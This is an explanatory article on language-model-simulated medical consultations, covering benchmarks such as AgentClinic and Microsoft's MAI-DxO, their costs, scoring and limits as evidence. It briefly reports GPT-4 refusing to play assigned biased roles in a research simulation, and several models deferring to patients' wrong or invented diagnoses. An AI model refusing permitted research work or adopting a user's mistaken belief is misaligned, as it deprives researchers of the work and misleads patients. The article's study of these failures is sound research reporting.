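# Simulating Doctors and Patients with Language Models: Uses, Ethics and Limits as Evidence

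## What a simulated consultation is and who plays which part

A simulated consultation is a conversation between a doctor and a patient in which a large language model (LLM) plays one part or both. An LLM is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Researchers and companies use these consultations mainly to measure how well medical AI questions a patient and reaches a diagnosis, but also to train that AI and to give medical students practice. Because no real patient takes part, nobody is harmed and a developer can repeat the same case as often as necessary, but how well the results apply to real patients is an open question.

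### The parts and what each one holds

A language model becomes an agent when a program gives it a role, instructions and sometimes tools, and lets it act over several turns. Before each reply, the program sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far. The model returns the next line, and the program passes it to the other agent. One model can play every part in the same consultation, because the patient and doctor differ only in the text each receives.

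Most of that text comes from a written case, called a vignette. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) built its vignettes from US licensing exam questions, de-identified hospital records and case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) generated 5,200 cases from encyclopedias and clinical guidelines, none based on a real patient's record. The program then divides the vignette among the agents. *AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives symptoms, habits and past illnesses to the patient agent, and laboratory and imaging reports to the agent that returns test results. Only the scoring agent sees the whole record, including the diagnosis and treatment.

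The patient agent can describe its symptoms but is not given the diagnosis. A real patient with chest pain rarely knows the cause, and an agent that had the diagnosis might reveal it. Developers often give the agent a persona, with traits such as education, mood or memory. In *AI Hospital*, GPT-4 generates a background and personality for each record before the conversation begins.

The doctor agent is usually the system under test. It starts with little more than the patient's complaint, and at each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. The test agent returns the results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single "Gatekeeper" that answers for both the patient and the laboratory and also has the final diagnosis. The researchers gave it rules against hinting, then asked physicians to review 508 of its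 responses. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

A moderator ends the encounter, and this moderator is often just a rule in the program. *AgentClinic* mostly allows 20 turns, and each question or test order uses one. Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) ran 15-turn sessions in *PatientHub*, a toolkit for simulated therapy, with a prompt to wrap up at turn 13. One of their patient agents could also leave early, and it left after 5.1 turns on average when the therapist agent was told to be dismissive.

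Finally, a judge model compares the doctor agent's conclusion with the reference answer, which is the diagnosis or decision that counts as correct. *AgentClinic* calls the judge model a "moderator". Reference answers can be wrong. Doctors who checked a sample of 50 records for Fan and colleagues found an obvious error in the diagnosis, reasoning or treatment in 6% of them.

### One heart attack, from complaint to score

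The following case is invented, except that its opening brief and first two test results come from examples in *AgentClinic*. The vignette describes a 58-year-old smoker who has had pressing chest pain for two hours, spreading to his left arm, with palpitations and shortness of breath. The reference answer is acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack). The doctor agent receives only an instruction to evaluate a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. After asking three questions and ordering three tests, it has the following facts.

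| What the doctor agent has learned | Where the fact came from |
|---|---|
| The pain began two hours ago and spreads to the left arm | Vignette |
| It began while the man was carrying shopping upstairs | Invented by the patient agent |
| He smokes | Vignette |
| His father died of a heart attack at 60 | Invented by the patient agent |
| Electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity): ST-segment elevation in leads II, III and aVF | Vignette |
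| Troponin I (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases): elevated | Vignette |
| Ultrasound of the heart: the lower wall moves weakly | Invented by the test agent |

The doctor agent then settles on a diagnosis of "inferior ST-elevation myocardial infarction", a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart, the location those three leads indicate. It has used six of its 20 turns.

Three of the seven facts have no basis in the vignette, and all three make a heart attack a more likely diagnosis. An agent that fills gaps with details that fit the rest of the case may well make it more typical, and so easier to diagnose, than the original.

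Developers disagree about how the patient agent should handle these gaps. Gong and colleagues let it give any plausible answer that does not contradict the record. Their program checks each reply against a list of individual facts, blocks any that contradict them and sends the agent a correction. The father's heart attack would pass that check, since nothing in the vignette rules it out. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric interviews, is stricter and counts any unsupported symptom or piece of history as a hallucination, or model fabrication.

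Missing test results are harder to handle, because any reply gives the doctor information. Nori and colleagues at first had the Gatekeeper answer "Not Available", but found that the doctor could tell from this which inquiries were not part of the published case. They switched to invented results that fit the case, without labeling them as invented. In *AI Hospital*, the test agent reports no abnormalities when the record has no result. For the man with chest pain, that rule would produce a normal ultrasound, which is evidence against a large heart attack and could lead a careful doctor agent away from the right answer.

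Scoring varies as well. The judge model in *AgentClinic* receives the reference answer and the doctor agent's answer and replies only yes or no to whether they are the same disease. Here it should reply yes. Nori and colleagues use a five-point scale on which 4 or more counts as correct:

- 5: identical to the reference answer, or strictly more specific
- 4: the right disease with a secondary detail missing, so that treatment would hardly change
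- 3: the right general category with a major error
- 2: only a superficial resemblance
- 1: no meaningful overlap

"Inferior ST-elevation myocardial infarction" is more specific than the reference answer and earns a 5. "Unstable angina", in which the heart's blood supply is dangerously low but the muscle has not yet died, would probably earn a 3 and count as wrong. To check the judge model, physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from human doctors. Their agreement with the judge model was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors', on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians found the judge model too strict.

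Fan and colleagues use a judge model to give one to four points for each part of a written report: symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, reasoning and treatment. A doctor agent that ordered an electrocardiogram at once without asking any questions could score well on the diagnosis but badly on the symptoms. A score for the diagnosis alone also leaves out the disposition, the choice of what to do next. If this man were at home, the urgent step would be to call an ambulance, well before anyone knew which wall of the heart was affected.

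### From patient actors to language models

Medical schools were simulating patients long before they had software for it. In 1963 Howard Barrows, a medical educator at the University of Southern California, began training people to play patients, because students wanted to practise before examining anyone who was ill. He called them "programmed patients" (Flanagan and Cummings, 2023, *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*). The psychometrician Geoff Norman came up with the later name, "standardized patient" (Hamilton, Molzahn and McLemore, 2024, *The Evolution From Standardized to Virtual Patients in Medical Education*). That name emphasized the method's main advantage, that every student meets the same problem. *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients* notes that some educators find "patient actor" too trivializing. However, that term distinguishes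 the people from the software.

Patient actors soon became part of exams. From 2004, US medical students had to pass a day of consultations with them to get a licence. The fee eventually reached $1,300, and about 35,000 people a year travelled to one of six sites, according to *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The sponsors suspended the exam in May 2020 because of the pandemic, and the licensing programme announced the following January that it would not bring the exam back (USMLE, 2021).

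Actors' wages are only part of the expense. Howley, Gliva-McConvey and Thornton (2009), in *Standardized Patient Practices*, surveyed 61 programmes, nearly all in the United States, and found average pay of about $16 an hour to play a case. But a new actor needed an average of 5.5 hours of training before a first performance, and the typical programme employed nearly five permanent staff. It costs more when researchers send actors into clinics to assess the quality of care. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a systematic review, cites costs of $60 to $150 per visit in an Indian project with about 8,000 visits, and $900 to $1,000 per visit in a South African project with about 400. Actors also tire, and their performances vary.

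Computers offered a way around this, though for decades a limited one. On 18 September 1972, a program called PARRY, which played a paranoid patient, conversed over a network with DOCTOR, which played a therapist largely by turning the patient's sentences into questions. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) reproduces the transcript. PARRY kept returning to horse races and crooked gamblers, and DOCTOR ended the session with a bill for $399.29. DOCTOR offered no diagnosis that could be scored.

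The virtual patients that medical schools later adopted were mostly scripted cases. In the branching kind, a student picks one of several options at each stage and the program shows what follows. The US licensing exams began using virtual patients in 1999. *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (Cook, Overgaard and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 85% of custom-made virtual patients cost more than $10,000 per case and took over 16 months to build. The paper's own patient agent worked from a one-page case description, answered free-text questions and cost $0.51 per conversation, including feedback for the student. The first cost is for building a case and the second is for running one, but the gap is wide enough to explain the move to language models.

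The cost difference matters most to anyone who tests AI. *AgentClinic*'s main comparison covers 11 models and 215 cases, or 2,365 consultations if every model is tested on every case. At the Indian project's rates, actors for that many consultations would cost between $142,000 and $355,000. At Cook and colleagues' rate, patient agents would cost about $1,200.

Multiple-choice exams are cheaper still, and developers relied on them for years. But an exam question gives the complaint, history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph and then lists the possible answers, so the model never has to decide what to ask. Nori and colleagues argue that this format can overstate a model's competence and hide faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. Gong and colleagues compare the exam to the theory paper of a driving test and the simulated consultation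 to the road test. Results from *AgentClinic* support the comparison, since a model's accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicted its accuracy when it had to draw out the same facts in conversation.

### What simulated consultations are for

Testing is the most visible use. A developer runs a doctor agent through a fixed set of cases and reports how often it was right, sometimes comparing it with human doctors who faced the same patient agent.

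Other teams make the patient agent difficult on purpose to find where the medical AI fails. *VeriSim* (2026) uses simulated patients who communicate badly, and *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tests a chatbot that helps people decide about antidepressants. Simulated consultations also provide training material for AI, for example through self-play, in which a system practises with a patient played by a model. They are also used to teach students, which was Barrows's original purpose.

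These uses make different demands on the patient agent. If one bizarre simulated patient gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, engineers have found a fault worth examining, even if few real patients talk that way. But to support a claim that a system diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, the simulated patients must represent the whole range of people who will use the system.

Fidelity is how closely a patient agent's behaviour resembles that of real patients. Researchers often measure it by asking experts to read transcripts. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test built on general practice records, two senior physicians audited the patient agent's lines and judged 96.9% consistent with the source record and 93.8% clinically realistic. Predictive validity is how well results in simulation predict results with people, and reading transcripts cannot establish it.

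Suppose a doctor agent recognizes 90 of 100 simulated heart attacks, in conversations that physicians find lifelike. It then recognizes only 60 of 100 real ones, because many real patients call the pain indigestion and few of the simulated patients did. The simulated conversations had high fidelity, but the test had poor predictive validity. Conversely, a test whose patient agents talk in stilted paragraphs might still rank two doctor agents in the same order as a test with real patients.

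The problem is older than language models. Hamilton and colleagues reviewed six decades of teaching with actors and virtual patients and found that educators had made few extensive attempts to find out whether skill with a virtual patient carries over to the care of real ones.

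## Tests of AI doctors on simulated patients

AI Hospital and AgentClinic, first released as preprints in 2024, measured how much harder it is for a language model to diagnose a patient by asking questions and ordering tests than by reading a complete case. Microsoft's 2025 benchmark added difficult published cases, a price for every test and physicians who worked under the same rules. Microsoft's claim that its system diagnoses better than doctors is based on that benchmark and an expanded version that *Science* published in October 2026.

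### From exam questions to conversation

Fan and colleagues built AI Hospital from Chinese medical records. Models that had to question the patient agent and order tests themselves did markedly worse than a model that received the patient's whole record at once. The researchers then let several doctor agents discuss the cases they disagreed on, which raised accuracy, but not to the level of the model given the whole record.

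Schmidgall and colleagues also found, using AgentClinic, that models were much less accurate in conversation than on exams. For the main set of cases, GPT-4 turned each licensing exam question into a file with separate entries for each agent, and the researchers checked every file by hand. Eleven models then played the doctor against a GPT-4 patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the right diagnosis in 62.1% of cases, GPT-4 in 51.6%, Llama 3 70B in 19% and Llama 2 70B in 4.5%. On multiple-choice licensing questions, language models had reached 90.2% by November 2023. The worst-affected models were less than a tenth as accurate in conversation as on the exam. On cases from hospital records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 42.9% and GPT-4's to 34.0%.

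Having to ask questions explains only part of that fall, because the models also lost the exam's list of possible answers.

AgentClinic scores also depended heavily on the turn limit and on which model played the patient. When the researchers cut the limit from 20 turns to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. Raising it to 30 lowered accuracy slightly, possibly because the model performed worse in longer conversations. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases when another copy of GPT-4 played the patient, but 46% when a weaker model, Mixtral, did, probably because GPT-4 gave fuller answers as the patient. That six-point difference is larger than the gap between the top two models in the ranking.

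Three physicians took the same test and averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. The sample is too small and the scores too varied to tell whether any of the models outperformed doctors.

All these models are now obsolete, although the journal version of AgentClinic appeared only in April 2026. Newer models score much higher on newer tests. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which uses 254 dialogue cases, GPT-5 with a basic prompt made the right diagnosis in 86.6% of cases, and a system called AI Doctor did so in 91.3%. AgentClinic used different cases, so the rise in scores is not an exact measure of progress. GPT-5 also did far worse on skills that a benchmark scoring only the final diagnosis would not measure. It scored 23.6% for its differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and 37.6% for treatment.

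### Bias and tools in AgentClinic

Schmidgall and colleagues also tested 23 biases, introducing each by adding a short passage to an agent's instructions. Some were errors of reasoning, such as giving too much weight to a recent case. Others were prejudices, such as a patient agent's distrust of its doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation.

GPT-4's accuracy changed little, falling from 52% to 48% when the patient agent reasoned badly and by less than two points in the other conditions. Mixtral's accuracy fell more, from 37% to 29% when the doctor agent had the reasoning bias. In the transcripts, Mixtral fixed on a recent diagnosis and ignored new symptoms. When its instructions included a racial bias, it hesitated to order necessary tests.

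GPT-4's steadiness is weak evidence that bias does little harm, because an experiment can only measure the effect of a bias that the agents display. In the runs on gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to follow the instruction to act out a bias in 25 of 215 conversations. The researchers suspect that its safety training caused the refusals, and they warn that a model that refuses to act out a bias may still have one.

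After each conversation, the researchers asked the patient agent to rate, from 1 to 10, its confidence in the doctor, its willingness to follow the treatment and its willingness to come back. Biased patient agents gave lower ratings, even though GPT-4's diagnoses were almost as accurate as with unbiased ones. But a model told to distrust its doctor will naturally report distrust, so the ratings cannot show how many real patients with the same prejudice would stop taking their medicine.

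In a further experiment, the doctor agent received one of six aids, including prompts to reason step by step, a textbook search and a notebook that it kept from case to case. Llama 3 gained the most, and its accuracy rose to 41.1% with the notebook, a relative improvement of up to 92%. GPT-3.5, by contrast, did worse with every aid, and the textbook search cut its accuracy by 27.1%. Scores with the notebook are harder to interpret, because a model may learn the habits of exam writers as well as medicine from its notes on earlier cases.

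### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark

In sequential diagnosis, a doctor starts with little information and chooses each question or test based on the last result. Nori and colleagues built their benchmark from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour.

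Each case opens with a summary of two or three sentences. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics had not helped.

The Gatekeeper, which responds to every question and test order, was OpenAI's o4-mini model in the 2025 version. It does not interpret results, and it refuses vague requests, so a doctor has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It describes a scan only after the doctor orders one. If a single finding would settle the diagnosis, the Gatekeeper reveals it only when the doctor orders the exact test that would show it.

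The researchers put a price on each step instead of limiting the number of turns a doctor can take. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions in a row. Ordering a test ends the visit, so a doctor who then wants to ask more questions pays for another visit. A language model converts each test order into US billing codes, and the program looks up what a large US health system charged for those codes in 2023. This worked for over 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.

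The price gives a doctor agent a reason not to order every available scan. It is also a rough proxy for the delay and discomfort that tests cause, though a cheap test can be more dangerous than an expensive one. The total also leaves out the later costs of a wrong diagnosis.

### MAI-DxO, a panel played by one model

Microsoft built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to do well under these rules. It is a set of instructions and procedures that can run on models from different companies. One language model plays five doctors:

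- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
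- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates and then agrees whether to ask a question, order a test or make a diagnosis. In one version, it also sees the running bill and can cancel tests after learning their price. In the most expensive version, several panels work on the same case separately, and another panel chooses among their answers.

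One case shows how the panel can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, o3 considered from the first round whether a poison found in a hospital was the cause, and it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this. The total cost was $795.

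The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across all the models that Nori and colleagues tried, and weaker models gained most. On its own, o3 solved 78.6% of cases. A single panel without a budget raised this to 81.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The panel also cut o3's average cost from $7,850 to $4,735, a statistically significant reduction.

Memorized answers are unlikely to explain these results. The researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases and did not test any system on them until they had settled their methods. Most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the earlier cases.

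### When the record does not contain the test

A significant fraction of the physicians' and models' requests were for facts missing from the published case. The Gatekeeper invents results for these requests, which keeps the gaps from serving as clues but also creates a measurement problem.

The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, and it returns what the test would probably have found. Real tests are less reliable. If a blood test detects a disease in 80% of the people who have it, 20 of 100 real patients with the disease would get a negative result, and some of their doctors would abandon the right diagnosis. If the Gatekeeper gives the most likely result each time, all 100 simulated patients test positive, which raises the doctor agent's accuracy without any improvement in its skill.

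The physicians who checked the Gatekeeper's replies for leaks saw both real and invented results. But reviewers who look for leaks in individual replies can easily miss that the invented results lack the occasional misleading one, because each is reasonable on its own.

Both sides used the same Gatekeeper, so the invented results distort comparisons between doctors less than they distort the accuracy figures. They may still favour whoever orders more tests. In the 2025 experiment, o3 on its own ran up more than twice the physicians' costs, so it probably also received more invented evidence. Two doctors working on the same case can also receive different invented facts, which makes their problems slightly different.

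A better simulator could generate missing test results using each test's known error rates, so that some results are misleading. Researchers could also report accuracy separately for cases in which every important finding came from the record.

### How the physicians' score changed

For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians typed their questions into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper and worked only on the 56 most recent cases. On average they solved 19.9%, and the best solved 41%.

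The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians were all generalists and worked without search engines, textbooks, specialists, colleagues or AI. The researchers banned search because the original cases are online and some search engines now add AI-generated answers. They acknowledged that real doctors look things up and refer difficult patients to specialists, and they called the physicians' score a "first-order approximation".

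*Science* published the new version on 22 October 2026. In this version, the physicians could consult references, and GPT-5 replaced o3 as the main model. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the references as textbooks and the internet. The table covers the *New England Journal* cases and combines the preprint's figures with those in DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the *Science* paper.

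| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy, 2025 | Cost per case, 2025 | Accuracy, 2026 | Cost per case, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 | about 22% | – |
| Physicians with references | – | – | about 36% | $4,725 |
| Model alone (o3 in 2025, GPT-5 in 2026) | 78.6% | $7,850 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 80.9% | $2,241 |
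| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | – | – |

Physicians without references scored about the same in both versions, so most of the improvement probably came from access to references, which added about 14 points. The critics were right that the ban on references had handicapped the doctors. With references allowed, the AI's accuracy was a little over twice the physicians', down from the "four times higher" in the original headline, and a gap of about 47 points remained. Some of the physicians' gain might have come from finding the published case online, unless the researchers prevented that.

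Most of the lead comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, about 43 points above the physicians with references, and the panel added another 4.3 points. Yesil (2026) makes the same point in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*.

On these hard cases, MAI-DxO without a budget cost about $700 more per case than physicians with references, while the version with a budget cost less than half as much as the physicians. Reuters reported that the orchestrator's work-ups cost less than those of human doctors, but per case this was true only of the version with a budget. Total spending per correct diagnosis was lower even without a budget, at about $6,500 compared with about $13,100 for the physicians.

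The *Science* paper also added 325 cases of emergency patients, which partly answers the objection that the benchmark consisted of rare conditions. DoNews reports that MAI-DxO scored about 80% on these cases and physicians about 47%. MAI-DxO's lead on these more ordinary cases was still large, at about 33 points, but smaller than its 47-point lead on the hard cases.

The comparison is a reasonably fair test of one generalist with reference books against one AI system when both have to work through a text chat. It does not show that the system beats a hospital. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) noted that the doctors were not specialists working together, which is how hospitals handle their most puzzling patients. Most of the physicians were also working outside their usual field on the emergency cases, since they came from general practice and general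 internal medicine rather than emergency departments.

Nori and colleagues answered this objection in the preprint by arguing that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and that the AI's ability to do so is what makes it interesting. They left open whether the AI should be compared with an individual physician or with a team of generalists and specialists. The comparison with an individual matters to a patient in a remote clinic with one doctor, but only the comparison with a team would show whether the AI adds anything for a patient in a teaching hospital.

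The 2025 physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases each at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. A doctor with a real patient who had baffled colleagues would probably spend longer and order more tests. However, the comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the preprint's headline AI figures cover all 304 cases, and the models generally did better on the 56 that the physicians faced.

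### What fixed cases can measure

Tests like these work well for comparing how doctors gather information. Every doctor starts from the same summary, and the record shows each question asked, each test ordered and when the doctor stopped. Researchers can see that one system reached the diagnosis with a single question while another ordered a brain scan. They can also change one instruction and run the whole set again. Multiple-choice exams don't show how a doctor gathers information. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

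The benchmark does begin with a summary, though, and the Gatekeeper's answers are tidier than a patient's. It replies in clinical language, and Nori and colleagues compare the task to extracting information from a medical record. In the hand sanitizer case, the panel saved more than $2,600 because the patient confessed as soon as it asked. A real patient in treatment for alcohol withdrawal might well have denied it, and the panel would have had to find the answer another way. Tests such as VeriSim address that problem directly with deliberately difficult patient agents, and an Oxford trial had people play the patients instead.

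The cases are tidy too. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) points out that doctors write up published cases after they know the diagnosis, and that journals choose them for their teaching value. An author who knows that the patient had scurvy will mention that he rarely ate fruit, which a junior doctor taking notes at night might leave out. Cases from hospital records reduce this problem, and a study of real emergency patients suggests that AI's advantage does not depend on published cases alone. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors when researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission.

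Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. A missed heart attack can kill within hours, while a missed case of scurvy usually leaves time for another appointment. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* compares several diagnostic benchmarks, including Microsoft's, and finds that none reports missed time-critical diagnoses separately. Doctorina MedBench does score critical conditions separately, and GPT-5 passed on this measure in 98.8% of cases.

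These tests cannot measure whether the AI improves anyone's health, because simulated patients don't recover or die as a result of the diagnosis. With real patients, a correct diagnosis may come too late to help, or the patient may not follow the advice. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to DoNews, the patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its judgment of who needs care first with independent assessments by doctors.

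The mix of cases also makes it hard to apply the 83% to a clinic. Nori and colleagues note that none of the *New England Journal* patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. If 10 of a clinic's 1,000 visitors had a serious disease, a system that recognizes 83% of serious disease would find about eight of them. If it also wrongly diagnosed serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it would send about 50 people for unnecessary tests and treatment. The *New England Journal* cases allow a rough estimate of the detection rate but not of the false-alarm rate.

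## Tests with confused, biased or distressed simulated patients

The patient agents in the benchmarks described so far mostly answered clearly and honestly, but real patients forget dates, hide their drinking or arrive sure they know what is wrong. Several studies from 2026 measured how much this behaviour affects medical AI by running the same cases with a cooperative patient agent and with a difficult one.

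### Changing only the patient

In these experiments the case, the doctor agent and the scoring stay the same, and only the patient agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a doctor agent diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly with a cooperative patient agent and 60 with a forgetful one. Apart from random variation between runs, the forgetfulness must have caused the drop. Records of real patients rarely let researchers isolate one trait like this, because forgetful patients also tend to be older and have more illnesses.

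The reasoning holds only if the patient agent behaves as instructed, which GPT-4 sometimes refused to do in AgentClinic's bias experiments. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested four models in the role of a very difficult patient and checked for nine scripted behaviours, such as hiding night sweats at first. Claude Opus 4.5 acted out all nine, and GPT-5.1 only two. If GPT-5.1 had played the patient, the doctor agents would have looked robust simply because their patients were cooperative.

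When a test changes a simulated patient's behaviour, everything else should stay the same. People with delusions are often distressed as well, so a chatbot that responds badly to them might be reacting to the delusion or to the distress. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) separates the two by using the same distress prompts with and without a delusional belief.

### Communication noise in VeriSim

*VeriSim* varies six aspects of how a patient communicates, termed noise. Each has five levels, from 0 (ideal) to 4 (extreme).

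| Kind of noise | Patient agent at level 0 | Patient agent at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Gives exact dates and times | Mixes up the order of events or merges separate episodes |
| Health literacy | Uses correct medical terms | Uses very basic words and struggles with numbers |
| Emotional state | Reports symptoms calmly | Exaggerates symptoms and assumes the worst |
| Communication style | Answers the question | Keeps changing the subject |
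| Social and cultural barriers | Shares everything | At first denies drinking or drug use |
| Cognitive processing | Is open to any diagnosis | Insists on a self-diagnosis |

A model told to act confused may invent symptoms, which would change the patient's illness as well as their behavior. Like Gong and colleagues' program, *VeriSim* checks each reply against the patient's record, but it also rejects claims that the record does not support. An index of about 100,000 medical terms helps it recognize everyday wording. If the patient takes metoprolol, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes because the index links that drug to high blood pressure, but "I take my diabetes pill" fails and the patient agent has to try again. After two failed retries, the program substitutes a reply with no medical content, such as "I'm not sure, can you ask me something else?" The check cut the rate of invented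 facts from 24.2% to 6.7%, so the medical facts stayed mostly constant.

The main experiment used 300 cases, some synthetic and some from real emergency department records. Each noisy patient had two kinds of noise at levels 1 to 3. All seven models that played the doctor became less accurate, by 15 to 25 percentage points, and their conversations grew 34% to 55% longer. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B, the most accurate model, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%. Accuracy also fell for two models with extra medical training, from 78.4% to 62.8% for Meditron-70B and from 64.2% to 41.8% for BioMistral-7B. Smaller models lost more accuracy than large ones. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 9.7 points with one kind of noise and 18 with three.

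These falls combine the effects of unclear speech and missing facts. In one sample conversation, a 21-year-old with HIV is too embarrassed to describe his genital sores, and the doctor agent diagnoses infectious mononucleosis. The record is the same as in the clean version, but the doctor agent gets less of it. It also makes an avoidable mistake by not following up when the patient hints at something embarrassing.

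Luo and colleagues tested the two effects separately, on five newer models and 85 cases. Vague or incoherent speech caused no significant loss of accuracy. Withholding information lowered accuracy by 9.9 points on average, and inventing symptoms lowered it by 22.4. The incoherent patients talked at length and still revealed the important facts, which may be why accuracy fell so little. *VeriSim* tested models from 2024 and earlier, so newer models may also be better at understanding muddled speech. The two studies can't confirm this because they used different cases and patient agents.

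Thorough questioning recovered some hidden facts but did little to protect against false ones. In one case, a patient with a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug denied some facts and invented a headache and a sore neck. With his real fever, these symptoms suggested meningitis, and four of the five doctor agents diagnosed it. The fifth asked what medicines he took and made the correct diagnosis.

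The evidence that *VeriSim*'s patients are realistic comes from one physician and one nurse, who read 300 transcripts and gave them an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. Both knew which kinds of noise each patient was supposed to show. Their ratings are good evidence that the patient agent followed its instructions and sounded plausible, but they don't measure how many real patients are as forgetful as a level 3 patient.

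### Patients who have diagnosed themselves

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) looked more closely at patients who insist on a wrong self-diagnosis. Its patient agent anchors on one explanation from the start and has a linked confirmation bias, favouring evidence that fits what it already believes.

The researchers used 1,273 US licensing exam questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini picked the wrong answer that a patient might most plausibly believe, then played a patient who believed it. This patient stressed the facts that fitted the belief and played down the others, but did not leave any out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of the four answers.

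All six models scored lower with the biased patient than with an unbiased one, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, GPT-4o-mini from 69.5% to 47.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 64% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 tended to adopt the patient's mistaken belief, which matched 81% of its wrong answers. Random errors would have matched it about a third of the time, since each question had three wrong answers.

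Instructions did little to help, and telling the models to separate facts from opinions step by step made four of the six less accurate. Using a model that reasons at length before it answers helped more. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model of this kind, scored 87.2% with unbiased patients and 85.1% with biased ones. When o1-mini read GPT-3.5's conversations with biased patients and chose the final answers, accuracy rose from 25% to 63.7%. Many of those conversations evidently contained the facts needed for the right answer, but GPT-3.5 had failed to use them.

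Those models are old, but newer ones also accept wrong diagnoses from simulated patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the whole case at the start, so that the patient agent had no new facts to add. The patient agent then argued for a diagnosis over three turns. When that diagnosis was wrong but close to the right one, the models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Some patients claimed to have a disease that does not exist, such as "Avernex syndrome". Gemma 3 27B made the invented disease its leading diagnosis in half of those conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

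The study also included a patient agent that expressed mild doubt without naming any disease. This agent changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of the agents that argued for a specific disease. Much of what looks like deference to a patient's belief may therefore be a reaction to any disagreement, which an experiment without this control would not have revealed.

### Chatbots for people in distress

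A mental-health chatbot can do harm gradually, through a series of replies that each seem kind, and this is harder to score than a wrong diagnosis. To capture it, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues built patient agents whose state of mind changes during the conversation, described in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026). Their 15 personas all have alcohol use disorder but differ in severity, background and readiness to change. Each has ten psychological ratings from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober.

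After each message from the chatbot, the patient agent goes through five steps:

1. It interprets the message in light of the persona's beliefs.
2. It updates the ten ratings.
3. It writes down why they changed.
4. It chooses a way of coping, such as changing the subject.
5. It writes its reply.

For example, a patient who believes he is beyond help might see advice to stop drinking completely as an impossible demand, and his hopelessness score would rise from 4 to 5.

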